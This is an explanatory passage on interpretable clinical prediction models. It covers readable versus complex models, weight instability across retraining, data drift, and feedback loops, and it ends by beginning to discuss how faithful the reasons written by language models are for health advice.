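
In a well-known case, a readable model exposed a dangerous pattern in pneumonia data. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same data contained a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthma patients with pneumonia had died less often because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. A system that classed them as low-risk and sent them home would have deprived them of that care.

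The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could check what else it had learned. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) later fitted an additive model to pneumonia data and found the same effect in its asthma term. In this kind of model, an expert can see the term before anyone uses the model, and can remove or redraw it.

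Similar patterns still turn up. McGough, Lyalina and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic pan-cancer and single-cancer models*, used sparse regression to predict the survival of 28,079 American cancer patients. Their model predicts longer survival for patients with a rearrangement of the ALK gene. For lung cancer, they attribute this to the drugs that now target ALK. A doctor who took the weight to mean that these tumours are mild, and so withheld the drug, would repeat the asthma mistake. The model also predicts shorter survival for patients with a long gap between the start of treatment and genetic testing, possibly because doctors order late tests for patients who have run out of standard options.

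Explanation methods can also reveal such patterns without readable weights, as layer-wise relevance propagation did with the odd effect of gastritis in the Essen network. A readable model adds certainty that the pattern is in the model and not a product of the explanation method. Someone still has to notice the pattern and know enough about hospital practice to recognise its cause.

### Similar past patients

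Another way to avoid explaining a formula is to show the doctor what happened to similar patients. *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for people with diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol at a clinic in Singapore. The system compares a patient with past patients on 69 characteristics and picks the ten most similar. If four of the ten developed a complication within five years, the predicted risk is 40%.

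Patients can understand this easily, and the doctor can look at the ten records. But ten people give only a rough estimate. If the true risk is 40%, an estimate from ten people will typically be off by about 15 percentage points.

The choice of the ten depends on how much each characteristic counts. *Decision Support for Managing Common Musculoskeletal Pain Disorders* (Granviken, Vasseljen and colleagues, 2024) describes a physiotherapy system in Norway that rates how closely a past patient resembles the new one on each of 29 characteristics, from 0 to 1, and takes a weighted average of these ratings. The paper's worked example uses five of the characteristics.

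| Characteristic | Weight | Similarity of patient A | Similarity of patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental distress | 8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Expectations | 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Number of pain sites | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Sleep | 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Ability to work | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Patient A is the closer match. If sleep didn't count, A would score 0.91 and B 0.93, and the physiotherapist would see B's treatment first. Showing her patient A therefore explains little unless she also knows the weights. Granviken and colleagues also chose how to rate similarity within each characteristic. They treat exercising on five days a week as equivalent to six or seven, but rate the similarity between no days and one day at only 0.4.

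The Norwegian system also shows only similar patients who recovered well. A physiotherapist might see three who improved after a treatment without learning how many others had the same treatment and did not improve.

Granviken and colleagues tried equal weights, weights learned from data and weights set by experts, and chose the experts' weights in order to reflect published evidence on prognosis. They then gave extra weight to characteristics they considered important for choosing a treatment, such as mental distress and insomnia. An expert can give a medical reason for such a weight, whereas the only reason for a learned weight may be that it fitted past patients.

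In Singapore, three clinicians agreed on weights from 1 to 10. They gave 10 to the number of years with each condition, 5 to age and 1 to the dose of each drug. But the software squares the weighted differences, so a weight of 10 counts a hundred times as much as a weight of 1, which the clinicians may not have intended. The software also filled in a normal value for long-term blood sugar in the 77% of patients who had no result on file, many of whom didn't have diabetes. Two patients can therefore match on blood sugar even if neither had it measured.

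| Model in the Singapore study | AUC |
|---|---|
| Similar patients, equal weights | 0.688 |
| Similar patients, clinicians' weights | 0.718 |
| Logistic regression | 0.695 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.764 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.766 |

The clinicians' weights improved the predictions, but the best model used weights learned from the data. That model, the linear support vector machine, is a weighted sum, so its weights can also be read. Logistic regression is also a weighted sum but scored 0.07 lower, probably because the researchers fitted the two models differently. This makes the study a weak basis for general claims about expert and learned weights.

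### Accuracy on structured records

Two recent studies compare readable and complex models on large sets of structured records, in which every input is a named characteristic. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Şakiroğlu and Çolak, 2026) used 387,407 emergency visits to predict which patients the hospital would admit. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* (Habbous, Austin and colleagues, 2026) predicted death within a year for 12.1 million adults in Ontario.

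| Prediction | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | Logistic regression | 0.742 |
| | Additive model with ten pair terms | 0.817 |
| | Gradient boosting (many decision trees) | 0.821 |
| Death within a year | Logistic regression | 0.926 |
| | CatBoost (many decision trees) | 0.933 |

In the emergency study, the additive model scored within 0.004 of the complex one, and logistic regression scored far lower. The additive model's curves and pair terms seem to have captured nearly everything the complex model could use. They also show that the trend in the predicted chance of admission changes at around five regular medicines, and that even a brief fall in blood oxygen raises that chance considerably. The models predict what doctors decided in the past, which is not quite the same as predicting how ill the patients were.

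The Ontario comparison is less favourable to the readable model than the AUCs suggest. Advice based on a risk threshold depends on accurate risk estimates, and AUC doesn't measure that accuracy. When Habbous and colleagues compared predicted with actual death rates across 100 groups, logistic regression was off by 0.22 percentage points on average and CatBoost by 0.03. Only 1% of the population died, so 0.22 points is about a fifth of the average risk. They designed their model to adjust for differences between groups in research, where this accuracy may matter more than an explanation for each person.

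*Explainability in action* states that collections of decision trees have repeatedly outperformed linear models on small and medium-sized tables of health data. This conflicts with Rudin's view less than it seems to, because she also considers linear models too simple for many problems. Her claim is about the best readable model, which is often an additive model or a carefully optimised tree.

### Genes, notes and images

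In Keyl and colleagues' comparison with a ten-characteristic model, both the number of characteristics and the type of model differed. McGough and colleagues varied the two separately, using a dataset that includes the mutation status of more than 300 genes.

| Characteristics offered to the model | Concordance index |
|---|---|
| 9, including cancer type, stage, age and general fitness | 0.63 |
| 29 clinical characteristics | 0.66 |
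| 2,059, most of them genetic | 0.673 |

All three models are weighted sums whose weights can be read. Going from 29 characteristics to 2,059 improved the index by about 0.01. McGough and colleagues then tried a random survival forest, which can represent curved relationships and interactions, and found no improvement. On these data, neither adding many more characteristics nor using a more complex model improved much on a short clinical formula.

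The effect of using more characteristics varied by cancer, which the average does not show. With models trained on all cancers together, the index for melanoma rose from 0.64 with 29 characteristics to 0.72 with the full list, while the index for kidney cancer fell from 0.63 to 0.55. The test data included only about 130 to 140 patients with each of these cancers, and McGough and colleagues treat such figures as descriptive. Still, the differences are a reason to check a model's performance separately for each disease.

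None of these three studies from 2026 used images or the text of clinical notes. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks, and attributes this to the lack of noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so researchers can use the data to tell good models from bad ones. Medicine often combines noisy problems with less noisy ones. For example, it is fairly definite whether a microscope image contains tumour cells, but much less certain whether the cancer will return. A hospital may therefore need a neural network to turn an image into a few findings, and then a readable model to combine those findings with the rest of the record.

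Bakumenko and colleagues' intensive care system has roughly this form, and its readable part ends at the point where the notes become a number.

Rudin describes a network that goes further by comparing parts of an image with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were derived from. However, recognising a bird is much easier to check than predicting a relapse. The network also learns for itself what counts as a resemblance, so it is still unclear why two cases count as alike, as it is when a system compares similar patients.

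Present evidence suggests that a readable model can perform nearly as well as a complex one when the inputs are named characteristics, the outcome is noisy, and the model allows curves and a few interactions. It is likely to do worse if it can use only straight lines or if much of the useful information is in raw text or images. With data from millions of patients, a complex model can also estimate the size of the risk slightly better.

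### Several hundred readable terms

Anyone can read all 72 weights in the chemotherapy model where seventy minor characteristics replace CRP. Once we choose a reference patient, we also know exactly how much each characteristic contributed to the advice. But the advice is still hard to explain to someone, because a short list of contributions can't account for it.

In McGough and colleagues' model, for example, sparse regression kept 354 of 2,059 characteristics. Rudin cites the old estimate from psychology that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, give or take two, and a list of 354 is about fifty times as long. An engineer can search the list for errors or strange weights, and software can immediately calculate exactly how much each characteristic contributed to a patient's result. A doctor with ten minutes for the patient would still need a summary, which raises the same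 questions about cutoffs and groups as a summary of a neural network.

Some of the terms would also be hard to interpret individually. The study describes each laboratory test in up to eleven ways, such as the average, the slope between the last two results and the share of abnormal results, over both two months and two years, so one test can appear in 22 forms. The weight on the average is its effect when the other forms stay the same, which rarely happens in a real patient. Other inputs are coordinates from software that places genes on a map according to how their proteins interact. A doctor could look up the weights on these coordinates but would have no way of knowing what a high value means.

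An experiment with rules suggests that people prefer a summary even when they can read the details. Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, used 301 rules to predict arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Software had extracted the rules from a group of neural networks, so they are not a readable model in Rudin's sense, although they look like one to the user. Thirty volunteers, some of them AI experts, rated three displays for four patient profiles: the rules that applied to the patient, a chart of the main factors and a ranked list of those factors. The volunteers found the rules harder to interpret and less useful than either summary, and the AI experts' ratings did not differ significantly from the others'.

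The volunteers rated how understandable the displays seemed, but nobody tested whether they had understood the prediction correctly. The ranked list may have misled them, because a patient could easily mistake its percentages for shares of the risk. They are scores based on how often each factor appears in the rules. For one patient with a predicted risk of 27%, the list gives the number of affected lymph nodes a weight of 100% and the type of radiotherapy 95%.

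The other option is to keep the model short by penalizing every term. Software would then drop all seventy minor characteristics from the chemotherapy model, since none of them noticeably improves the predictions. If the average patient has twenty of the seventy, the short model would in effect count twenty for everyone. It would give our patient, who has all seventy, a risk of about 18% instead of 27%. "Because of your stage and age" would then be a complete and faithful explanation of her estimated risk, but she would no longer be advised to have chemotherapy.

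## How weights change with new training data and new inputs

An explanation of one prediction applies to one version of the model and one state of the patient's record, even if the model has only a few readable weights. The record changes as laboratories report new results, and the model changes when hospitals retrain it on recent patients or add new kinds of data. A patient who asks the same question a year later may get a different answer, and her doctor then has to work out whether the patient or the model changed.

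### Four kinds of change

In the simplest case, a patient gets a new test result while the model is locked, meaning its weights stay fixed until the hospital installs a new version. In the chemotherapy model with three characteristics, if the patient's CRP returns to normal, its contribution drops from 0.7 to zero and the advice reverses. When characteristics interact, a new value for one can also change the contribution of another that stayed the same. In the two-marker model, for example, low platelets raise CRP's contribution from 10 to 19 points.

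A locked model's contributions can change even when the patient's record doesn't, because they are measured against a reference patient. In the clinic where 20% of patients have raised CRP, our patient's raised CRP contributes 0.56 to the log-odds. If that share rises to 40% and the clinic updates the reference to match, the same CRP contributes only 0.42.

Retraining on new patients changes the weights, because the software fits them to different data. Every patient's contributions usually change as a result, even if their records have not. Adding a new type of input, such as a genetic test, also requires retraining, because the existing model has no weight for it. If the new input carries some of the same information as an old one, the old one's weight usually changes too.

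Even retraining on the same data can produce different weights. Training a neural network starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step, and different starting weights often lead to different final weights. Ordinary logistic regression rarely has this problem, because there is nearly always a single best set of weights for the data.

| Change | Weights | Contributions for one patient |
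|---|---|---|
| New data about the patient, locked model | Stay the same | Change |
| Retraining on new patients | Change | Usually change |
| Adding a new type of input | Change, with new weights for the new input | Usually change |
| Retraining on the same data with another random start | Change in a neural network | May change, even if the prediction doesn't |

To find out whether an update changed a neural network's explanations, a hospital has to compare contributions before and after the update, because comparing the weights directly is not very informative. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, moves the weights but leaves every prediction and contribution the same.

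### The same advice for opposite reasons

Suppose a model estimates the risk of relapse from two markers that usually occur together:

log-odds = −2.0 + a (marker A) + b (marker B)

In version 1, the weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The hospital retrains the model, and in version 2 the weights are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Doctors advise treatment when the risk is above 20%.

| Patient | Risk, version 1 | Risk, version 2 | Treatment advised? |
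|---|---|---|---|
| Both markers | 26.9% | 26.9% | Yes, by both versions |
| A only | 25.0% | 13.0% | Only by version 1 |
| B only | 13.0% | 25.0% | Only by version 2 |
| Neither marker | 11.9% | 11.9% | No |

A patient with both markers gets the same risk estimate and the same advice from both versions, but the update changes the explanation from "mostly because of A" to "mostly because of B". Each explanation is faithful to the version in use at the time. For a patient with only A, the update reverses the advice, although nothing about her has changed.

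A small change in the training data can produce this reversal. Suppose the data contain 1,000 patients, of whom ten have only A and ten have only B. The two versions make identical predictions for the other 980. For the ten patients with only A, version 1 predicts 2.5 relapses and version 2 predicts 1.3, and these figures are swapped for the ten with only B. A difference of about one relapse in a group of ten can easily be due to chance, so training on a slightly different sample of patients could produce either version. The two versions would score almost the same on a test of overall accuracy.

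Adding an input can have the same effect. Before the hospital measured B, a model with only A would have weighted A at nearly 1.0, because most patients with A also had B. If the hospital adds B and the retrained model is version 2, A's contribution falls from about 1.0 to 0.1. This drop may involve no new evidence about A, because the old model partly used A as a substitute for B, but a doctor might think new evidence had shown A to be unimportant.

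### Equally accurate models on patient data

Several models can predict about equally well but weigh characteristics differently, which researchers call model multiplicity. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for it in a neural network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and trained 15 versions of the network, with five random starts for each of three designs. On ordinary test data, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy, so there was little reason to prefer one to another.

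D'Amour and colleagues then tested how much each version relied on hospital routine. Creatinine is the blood value used to diagnose kidney injury. Staff usually measure it in the morning, and take extra samples at other times from patients who need closer monitoring. The time of a test can therefore help predict kidney injury without being a sign of disease. The researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Accuracy fell and varied much more between versions.

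The study compared two networks that differed only in their random start. The altered records changed one network's risk estimates far more than the other's. They also moved many estimates across the threshold for a warning, mostly for different patients or at different times in the two networks. This is good evidence that a random start can determine how much a network relies on hospital routine. The study didn't calculate contributions, but faithful explanations of the two networks would have to differ.

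In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) trained 200 neural networks on random resamples of the same patients. For some of them, they calculated SHAP values, which measure how much each characteristic contributes to a prediction. One dataset, from the Framingham Heart Study, covers 4,434 people and has only six characteristics: sex, age, cholesterol, body mass index, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The two blood pressures were the most important characteristics in one network but ranked at the bottom in some of the others. They usually rise and fall together, much like markers A and B. A broad record contains many such pairs, so it probably offers more opportunities for this kind of reversal.

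The predictions varied too. In a dataset of 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days, the predictions of a network trained in the usual way differed from the median of the 200 networks by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for 87% of patients, but we would expect only about 5% if the usual network were a typical member of the group. Part of the difference therefore probably comes from something other than the choice of patients, perhaps from how the researchers trained the networks.

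Rankings also changed with the random start in 68% of the 77 public datasets surveyed in *The Attribution Impossibility*. The survey measured global importance and was not limited to medicine. The paper shows that some types of model are more prone to this than others. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, so whichever of two correlated characteristics it uses first captures most of their shared information and leaves little for the other. In the paper's simplest formula, the first receives 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as much importance as the second, where ρ is their correlation. This ratio is about 2 at a correlation of 0.7 and more than 5 at 0.9, but it tends to be smaller in practice. A random forest builds its trees independently, so the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

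The largest test of random starts in medicine used images, which have no list of named characteristics. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. Within each group of 50, the networks differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, all but two of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable from the most accurate one in their group. Yet the share of cases on which a group's 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

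Statistically indistinguishable networks may still differ in accuracy. In one breast ultrasound group, accuracy varied by up to 16%, and a larger set of test images might have shown that some networks were worse. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since for some cases, all 50 networks were wrong.

According to Lockfisch and colleagues, two networks that estimate probabilities well tend to disagree about roughly as many patients as each gets wrong. More accurate networks should therefore disagree less, and on breast ultrasound they did. Using a larger network raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of cases on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. For noisy outcomes such as relapse or death, better models can reduce error only so far, so some disagreement will probably remain.

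### Changing patients and record systems

When a locked model stays in use for years, current patients gradually become less like those in its training data, a process known as drift. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) studied drift at a hospital in Southampton, England, in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*. They trained a collection of decision trees on 40,309 emergency visits to predict which patients the hospital would admit, then applied the unchanged model to later visits, including those in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

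For each visit, the researchers calculated every characteristic's share of the total contributions. Around the first lockdown, the average shares of breathing rate, means of arrival and the main finding at triage rose, while those of the patient's complaint and the number of other illnesses fell. These shares shifted because the mix of patients changed, even though the model's weights stayed the same. For instance, fewer people walked in with minor injuries, so a higher proportion of patients arrived by ambulance, which the model associates with admission.

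The model's AUC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it, but it had not measurably dropped in the first weeks of March 2020, when patients' behaviour had already changed. Duckworth and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring contributions for early signs that a model may need retraining. But the shares must add up to 100%, so one characteristic's share can fall merely because another's rises. A locked model also can't reflect a change in how a characteristic relates to patients' outcomes. If a fast breathing rate became twice as dangerous, the model would assign it the same contribution as before, and the change would show only in the outcomes.

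The pandemic also affected a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version of this system, the Epic Sepsis Model, was a regression model with fixed weights, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that daily alerts rose from 953 in the three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases to 1,363 in the three weeks after, although the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

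The study did not check how many alerts were correct, and hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average. But even an accurate alert could be unhelpful, because many hospitals' sepsis procedures are designed for bacterial infections. An explanation of such an alert could accurately describe how the model produced it and still support the wrong treatment.

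Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a longer period. The Care Assessment Needs score estimates a US veteran's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. It is a logistic regression trained on data from 2016. Kolla and colleagues applied its original weights to more than 5 million veterans a year and compared its predictions with what happened. Among veterans with scores in the top tenth, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% in the first year to 14.3% in the last. The number of false alarms rose by 18,288.

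Most of this drift seems to have little to do with the weights. The share of veterans who were admitted to hospital or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The score is a percentile rank, so it classes about 10% of veterans as high-risk every year, however many fall ill. Even if it had continued to identify the same share of cases, the 18.3% would have fallen to about 14.4%, almost exactly what Kolla and colleagues observed. This may also be why the drift persisted when they removed the inputs that had changed most and retrained the model on the 2016 data.

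When a system defines its high-risk group by percentile rank, a veteran can move into or out of the group because other veterans' risks have changed, even if her own record, the weights and her estimated risk stay the same. The contributions of her data to that estimate would not show why she moved, so an explanation would also have to mention the other veterans.

For small but frequent shifts, Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration, which adjusts a model's output without changing the weights of its inputs. Recalibration can also change the advice without changing how much each input contributes to the log-odds. If the hospital in the example with markers A and B lowers the constant from −2.0 to −2.5 because relapses have become rarer, the estimated risk for a patient with both markers drops from 26.9% to 18.2%, and she no longer qualifies for treatment.

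A model's inputs can change when the record system does, even if the patients stay the same. In 2008, a Boston hospital switched the software for its intensive care records, and almost every measurement received a new code. The code for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, used 21,877 intensive care stays to test how such a change affects predictions of death. With the original codes as inputs, the AUC of a random forest fell by up to 0.29. A model trained on the old codes would process a patient in the new system as if heart rate had never been measured, and an explanation of its prediction would reflect that missing value instead of the patient's actual heart rate.

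Nestor and colleagues retrained the models every year on all earlier data, but most took a long time to recover, probably because most of those data still had the old codes. Combining the 181 measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that the old and new codes for heart rate counted as the same concept, worked much better. The largest fall in the random forest's AUC was then only 0.06. The concepts also have names that a doctor would recognise, which should make explanations easier to compare before and after a change of codes.

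Regular retraining can prevent much of the gradual decline in performance. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the AUC of an unchanged model fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. The AUC of a model retrained weekly fell only from 0.851 to 0.838, and its risk estimates were much more accurate at the end. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly. Over five years, weekly retraining produces about 260 sets of weights and monthly retraining only 60, so monthly seems preferable if someone may later have to explain a past recommendation.

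Weights can also differ between hospitals. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and hospitals now adjust it to their own past patients before using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to detect 60% of sepsis cases |
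|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 |

At these thresholds, a score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not in Cleveland or Atlanta. The new version was more accurate than the old one everywhere, so the local adjustment may well be worthwhile. But it can give hospitals with the same product different weights, so a doctor who changes jobs can't assume her old hospital's explanations apply at the new one.

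### When advice changes the training data

A model in use also influences the data for its next version. Suppose doctors follow the advice of version 1 in the example above and treat every patient with both markers, which halves their risk from 26.9% to 13.4%. The hospital then retrains the model on these patients without recording who received the treatment. Patients with neither marker still have a risk of 11.9%. To match the new data, the weights of A and B must add up to about 0.14, down from 1.0.

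The new version estimates a risk of 13.4% for the next patient with both markers and advises against treatment. Her explanation shows the markers having little effect, although they are just as dangerous as before for an untreated patient. If doctors follow this advice, the relapse rate will return to 26.9%, and a later version will recommend treatment again. This resembles the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, except that here the model's own advice causes it.

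Including treatment as an input helps only if some similar patients were not treated. If doctors treat everyone with both markers and nobody else, the data can't separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the markers. Patients who decline the advice provide some of the missing information, but they may differ in other ways from those who accept it. A randomised trial would be more reliable. At a minimum, the hospital has to record what the model advised and what the doctor did.

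A system's advice can also affect its later training data through the tests doctors order. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study that found the Epic model was responding to whether patients had already received diagnostic tests or treatments, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis. If the model's alerts prompt doctors to order blood cultures, patients with high scores will have more cultures in later training data partly because of the model, and a retrained version may give cultures the wrong weight.

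The definition of the outcome can make this worse. In the 2026 study of the Epic model, a patient counts as a sepsis case if they have organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, and the suspicion is inferred from a culture and antibiotics. An alert that leads a doctor to order both can therefore help turn a patient with organ dysfunction into a recorded sepsis case, and the alert then appears correct even if the patient had no infection.

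The size of this effect in practice is unclear. Sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed about the same after the new version went into use, which counts against a large effect. But all four had already been using alerts from the old version, so there is no comparison with a period without alerts. The past records used to adjust the new version may also include patients whom doctors tested and treated because of the old version's alerts.

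### Keeping old versions and explanations

The most basic remedy is to store every version of the model. Each version includes the weights, the threshold, the reference patient and, as the new code for heart rate shows, the software that turns a health record into inputs. The hospital also needs a copy of the patient's data from the time of the advice, because staff may later correct or add to the record.

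A stored version of the model can help to separate a change in the patient from a change in the model. Suppose a patient had both markers last year and a risk of 26.9% under version 1. Marker B has since disappeared, and version 2 now gives her a risk of 13.0%. Version 1 gives 25.0% on her current record, so the loss of B seems to explain 1.9 points of the fall and the update the other 12.0. But version 2 gives 26.9% on last year's record, which suggests that the loss of B explains all 13.9 points and the update none. The split depends on which change is considered first, as it does with interacting characteristics. Averaging the two results gives 7.9 points for the loss of B and 6.0 for the update, but showing the doctor all four predictions is probably clearer.

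The hospital should also save the explanation itself when it gives the advice, so that there is a record of what the doctor saw. Exact contributions are easy to recalculate from a stored version of the model, but LIME, sampled Shapley values and simulated futures can give slightly different results each time. At four bytes each, 350 contributions take up only 1.4 kilobytes, or 1.4 gigabytes for a million patients. But the Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a hospital might save full explanations only for scores that lead to an alert.

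Saved versions and explanations make old advice traceable, but they don't make the next version's explanations any more stable.

### Averaging and limiting change

Averaging several models reduces the influence of any one random start or sample of patients. If the hospital averages the risks from versions 1 and 2, a patient with both markers still has a risk of 26.9%. Measured against the risk of a patient with neither marker, A contributes 13.5 percentage points and B contributes 1.5 in version 1, and these figures are swapped in version 2. In the average, each contributes 7.5. A patient with only A has an average risk of 19.0%, just below the threshold, so the advice is not to treat her.

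When several models' predictions are averaged, averaging each characteristic's Shapley values across the models explains the average prediction exactly, though this takes more computing time. Matijevic and Yau object that an average of models is hard to interpret because the models use the characteristics differently, which seems too pessimistic for Shapley values.

The number of models needed depends on how close two characteristics are in importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the minimum as 2.71 × σ² / Δ², where Δ is the true difference in their importance and σ is how much that difference typically varies between models. With that many models, the chance of ranking the two in the wrong order is about 5%. If σ is twice Δ, the hospital needs 11 models, but if it is ten times Δ, it needs 271. Averaging can therefore establish the order of a few major characteristics with fairly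 few models, but probably not the order of hundreds of minor ones.

An average also hides disagreement between models, since the 19.0% for the patient with only A comes from one model that puts her well above the threshold and another that puts her well below it. Lockfisch and colleagues propose withholding the automatic prediction in such cases and referring the patient to a doctor. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues for measuring how much each person's prediction depends on the choice of model. Explanations could also show this disagreement, for example by stating that A contributes between 0.1 and 0.9 to the log-odds, depending on the model. For global rankings, *RoSHAP* (2026) estimates how each characteristic's importance varies when the model is retrained on resampled data, and favours characteristics that are both important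 and stable.

D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging isn't always the best choice. If some of the models rely on the time of a blood test, the average will too. They suggest testing the models for such faults first and keeping only those that pass. In their kidney example, a network trained without the time of day as an input was just as accurate on ordinary test data.

Another approach is to limit how far the weights may move in an update. The software can minimise

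error on the new data + λ × Σ (new weight − old weight)²

If version 1 were in use and new data only slightly favoured version 2, the weights would stay close to 0.9 and 0.1, because the small gain in accuracy would not outweigh the penalty. The weights would move if data from hundreds of new patients with only A showed that their risk is 13%. However, the penalty preserves an arbitrary choice, since there was originally no more reason to believe version 1 than version 2. It can also delay a necessary change, for example after a new drug has made a marker much less dangerous.

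In a neural network, a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the output, so it makes more sense to limit the change in predictions than in the weights. Matijevic and Yau's method trains a single network with a penalty for departing from the predictions of networks trained on resampled patients. Among the heart attack patients, this method's predictions differed from the median prediction by an average of 1.9 percentage points, down from 5.9, with no substantial change in AUC. In the Framingham data, the average difference fell from 8.8 to 5.7 points.

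This helps explanations less than it might seem to. In Matijevic and Yau's main results, the rank correlation between contributions in the new network and those in the usual one was 0.86 for the heart attack patients, 0.92 for Framingham and 0.53 for a dataset of seriously ill hospital patients. They did not test whether the new network's contributions stay the same after retraining. In our example, the two versions already agree on 98% of patients, so a penalty averaged over all patients would do little to stop their explanations from reversing.

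Hospitals can at least look for such reversals before installing an update. *AEGIS*, a system for checking successive versions of a medical model, tests each version on the same set of patients. In its sepsis example, the set has 4,067 patients, and the system rejects a version if its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it detects, is below 65%. Versions 1 and 2 could both pass such a test because their overall accuracy is almost the same. To catch the difference, the hospital would have to compare each patient's advice and contributions under the old and new versions, and include enough patients with unusual combinations such as A without B.

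## Tests of explanations written by language models

A hospital can compare contributions before and after an update only if it can calculate them. With a commercial language model it usually can't, because the company doesn't release the weights. The doctor instead gets an explanation in ordinary sentences, written by the same model that gave the advice. The explanation might name three facts from a record of thousands, and it will probably read well, but the doctor can't tell from reading it whether those facts influenced the advice.

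### How the reasons come about

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the tokens before it. It can have billions of weights, but none is specific to CRP in the way that 0.7 was in the chemotherapy model. The entry "CRP 48 mg/L" is split into a few tokens, and the weights that process them also process discharge letters and recipes. How much the entry affects the prediction depends on the surrounding text.

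Researchers with access to the weights can calculate each token's contribution, as Du and colleagues did for coded records. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) points out that the internal weighting of proprietary models is not directly observable. Outsiders can therefore only change the input to these models and see what happens to the output.

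The model produces its reasons like the rest of its answer, one token at a time. If the advice comes first, the reasons can't have influenced it. They are a likely continuation of the text, and a medically sensible justification usually follows medical advice. If the model writes out its reasoning first (a chain of thought), that text becomes part of the input for the advice and can affect it. But the input still includes the whole record, so the advice may depend on entries that the reasoning never mentions.

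### Products that read a patient's record

Several American products now give a language model access to a person's health records. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that users in the US could connect their medical records and Apple Health data. Free users get GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users get GPT-5.6 Sol. The help page *Health in ChatGPT* says ChatGPT may use the connected data "when relevant". An earlier help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, says answers can cite medical records "when applicable". *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar Microsoft product, which can connect to records from more than 50,000 American hospitals and other providers and links its answers to source material. Both companies say their products are not for diagnosis or treatment.

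Other products are for clinicians. Since September, ChatGPT for Healthcare has been able to read patient charts in Epic's record system, summarise them and point to the supporting entries, according to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026). When an answer draws on medical literature, it gives each source's title, journal, authors and date, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Healthcare*. The University of Pennsylvania's *Chart Hero*, an assistant still in testing in January 2026, links its answers to notes, images and scanned documents. Clinicians use Epic's own chart summary more than 16 million times a month.

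These links show where a statement came from, but not how much the linked entry influenced any advice. OpenAI reports that physicians rated 99.1% of ChatGPT's responses safe, based on 4,363 ratings of work with connected records. This is the company's own figure for the quality of the answers, and an answer can be safe even if the reasons given for it played no part in producing it.

### Changing one fact in the record

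To test whether a model's written reasons are faithful, a researcher changes one fact in the patient's record, runs the model again and sees whether the advice changes. She then checks whether the original reasons mentioned that fact.

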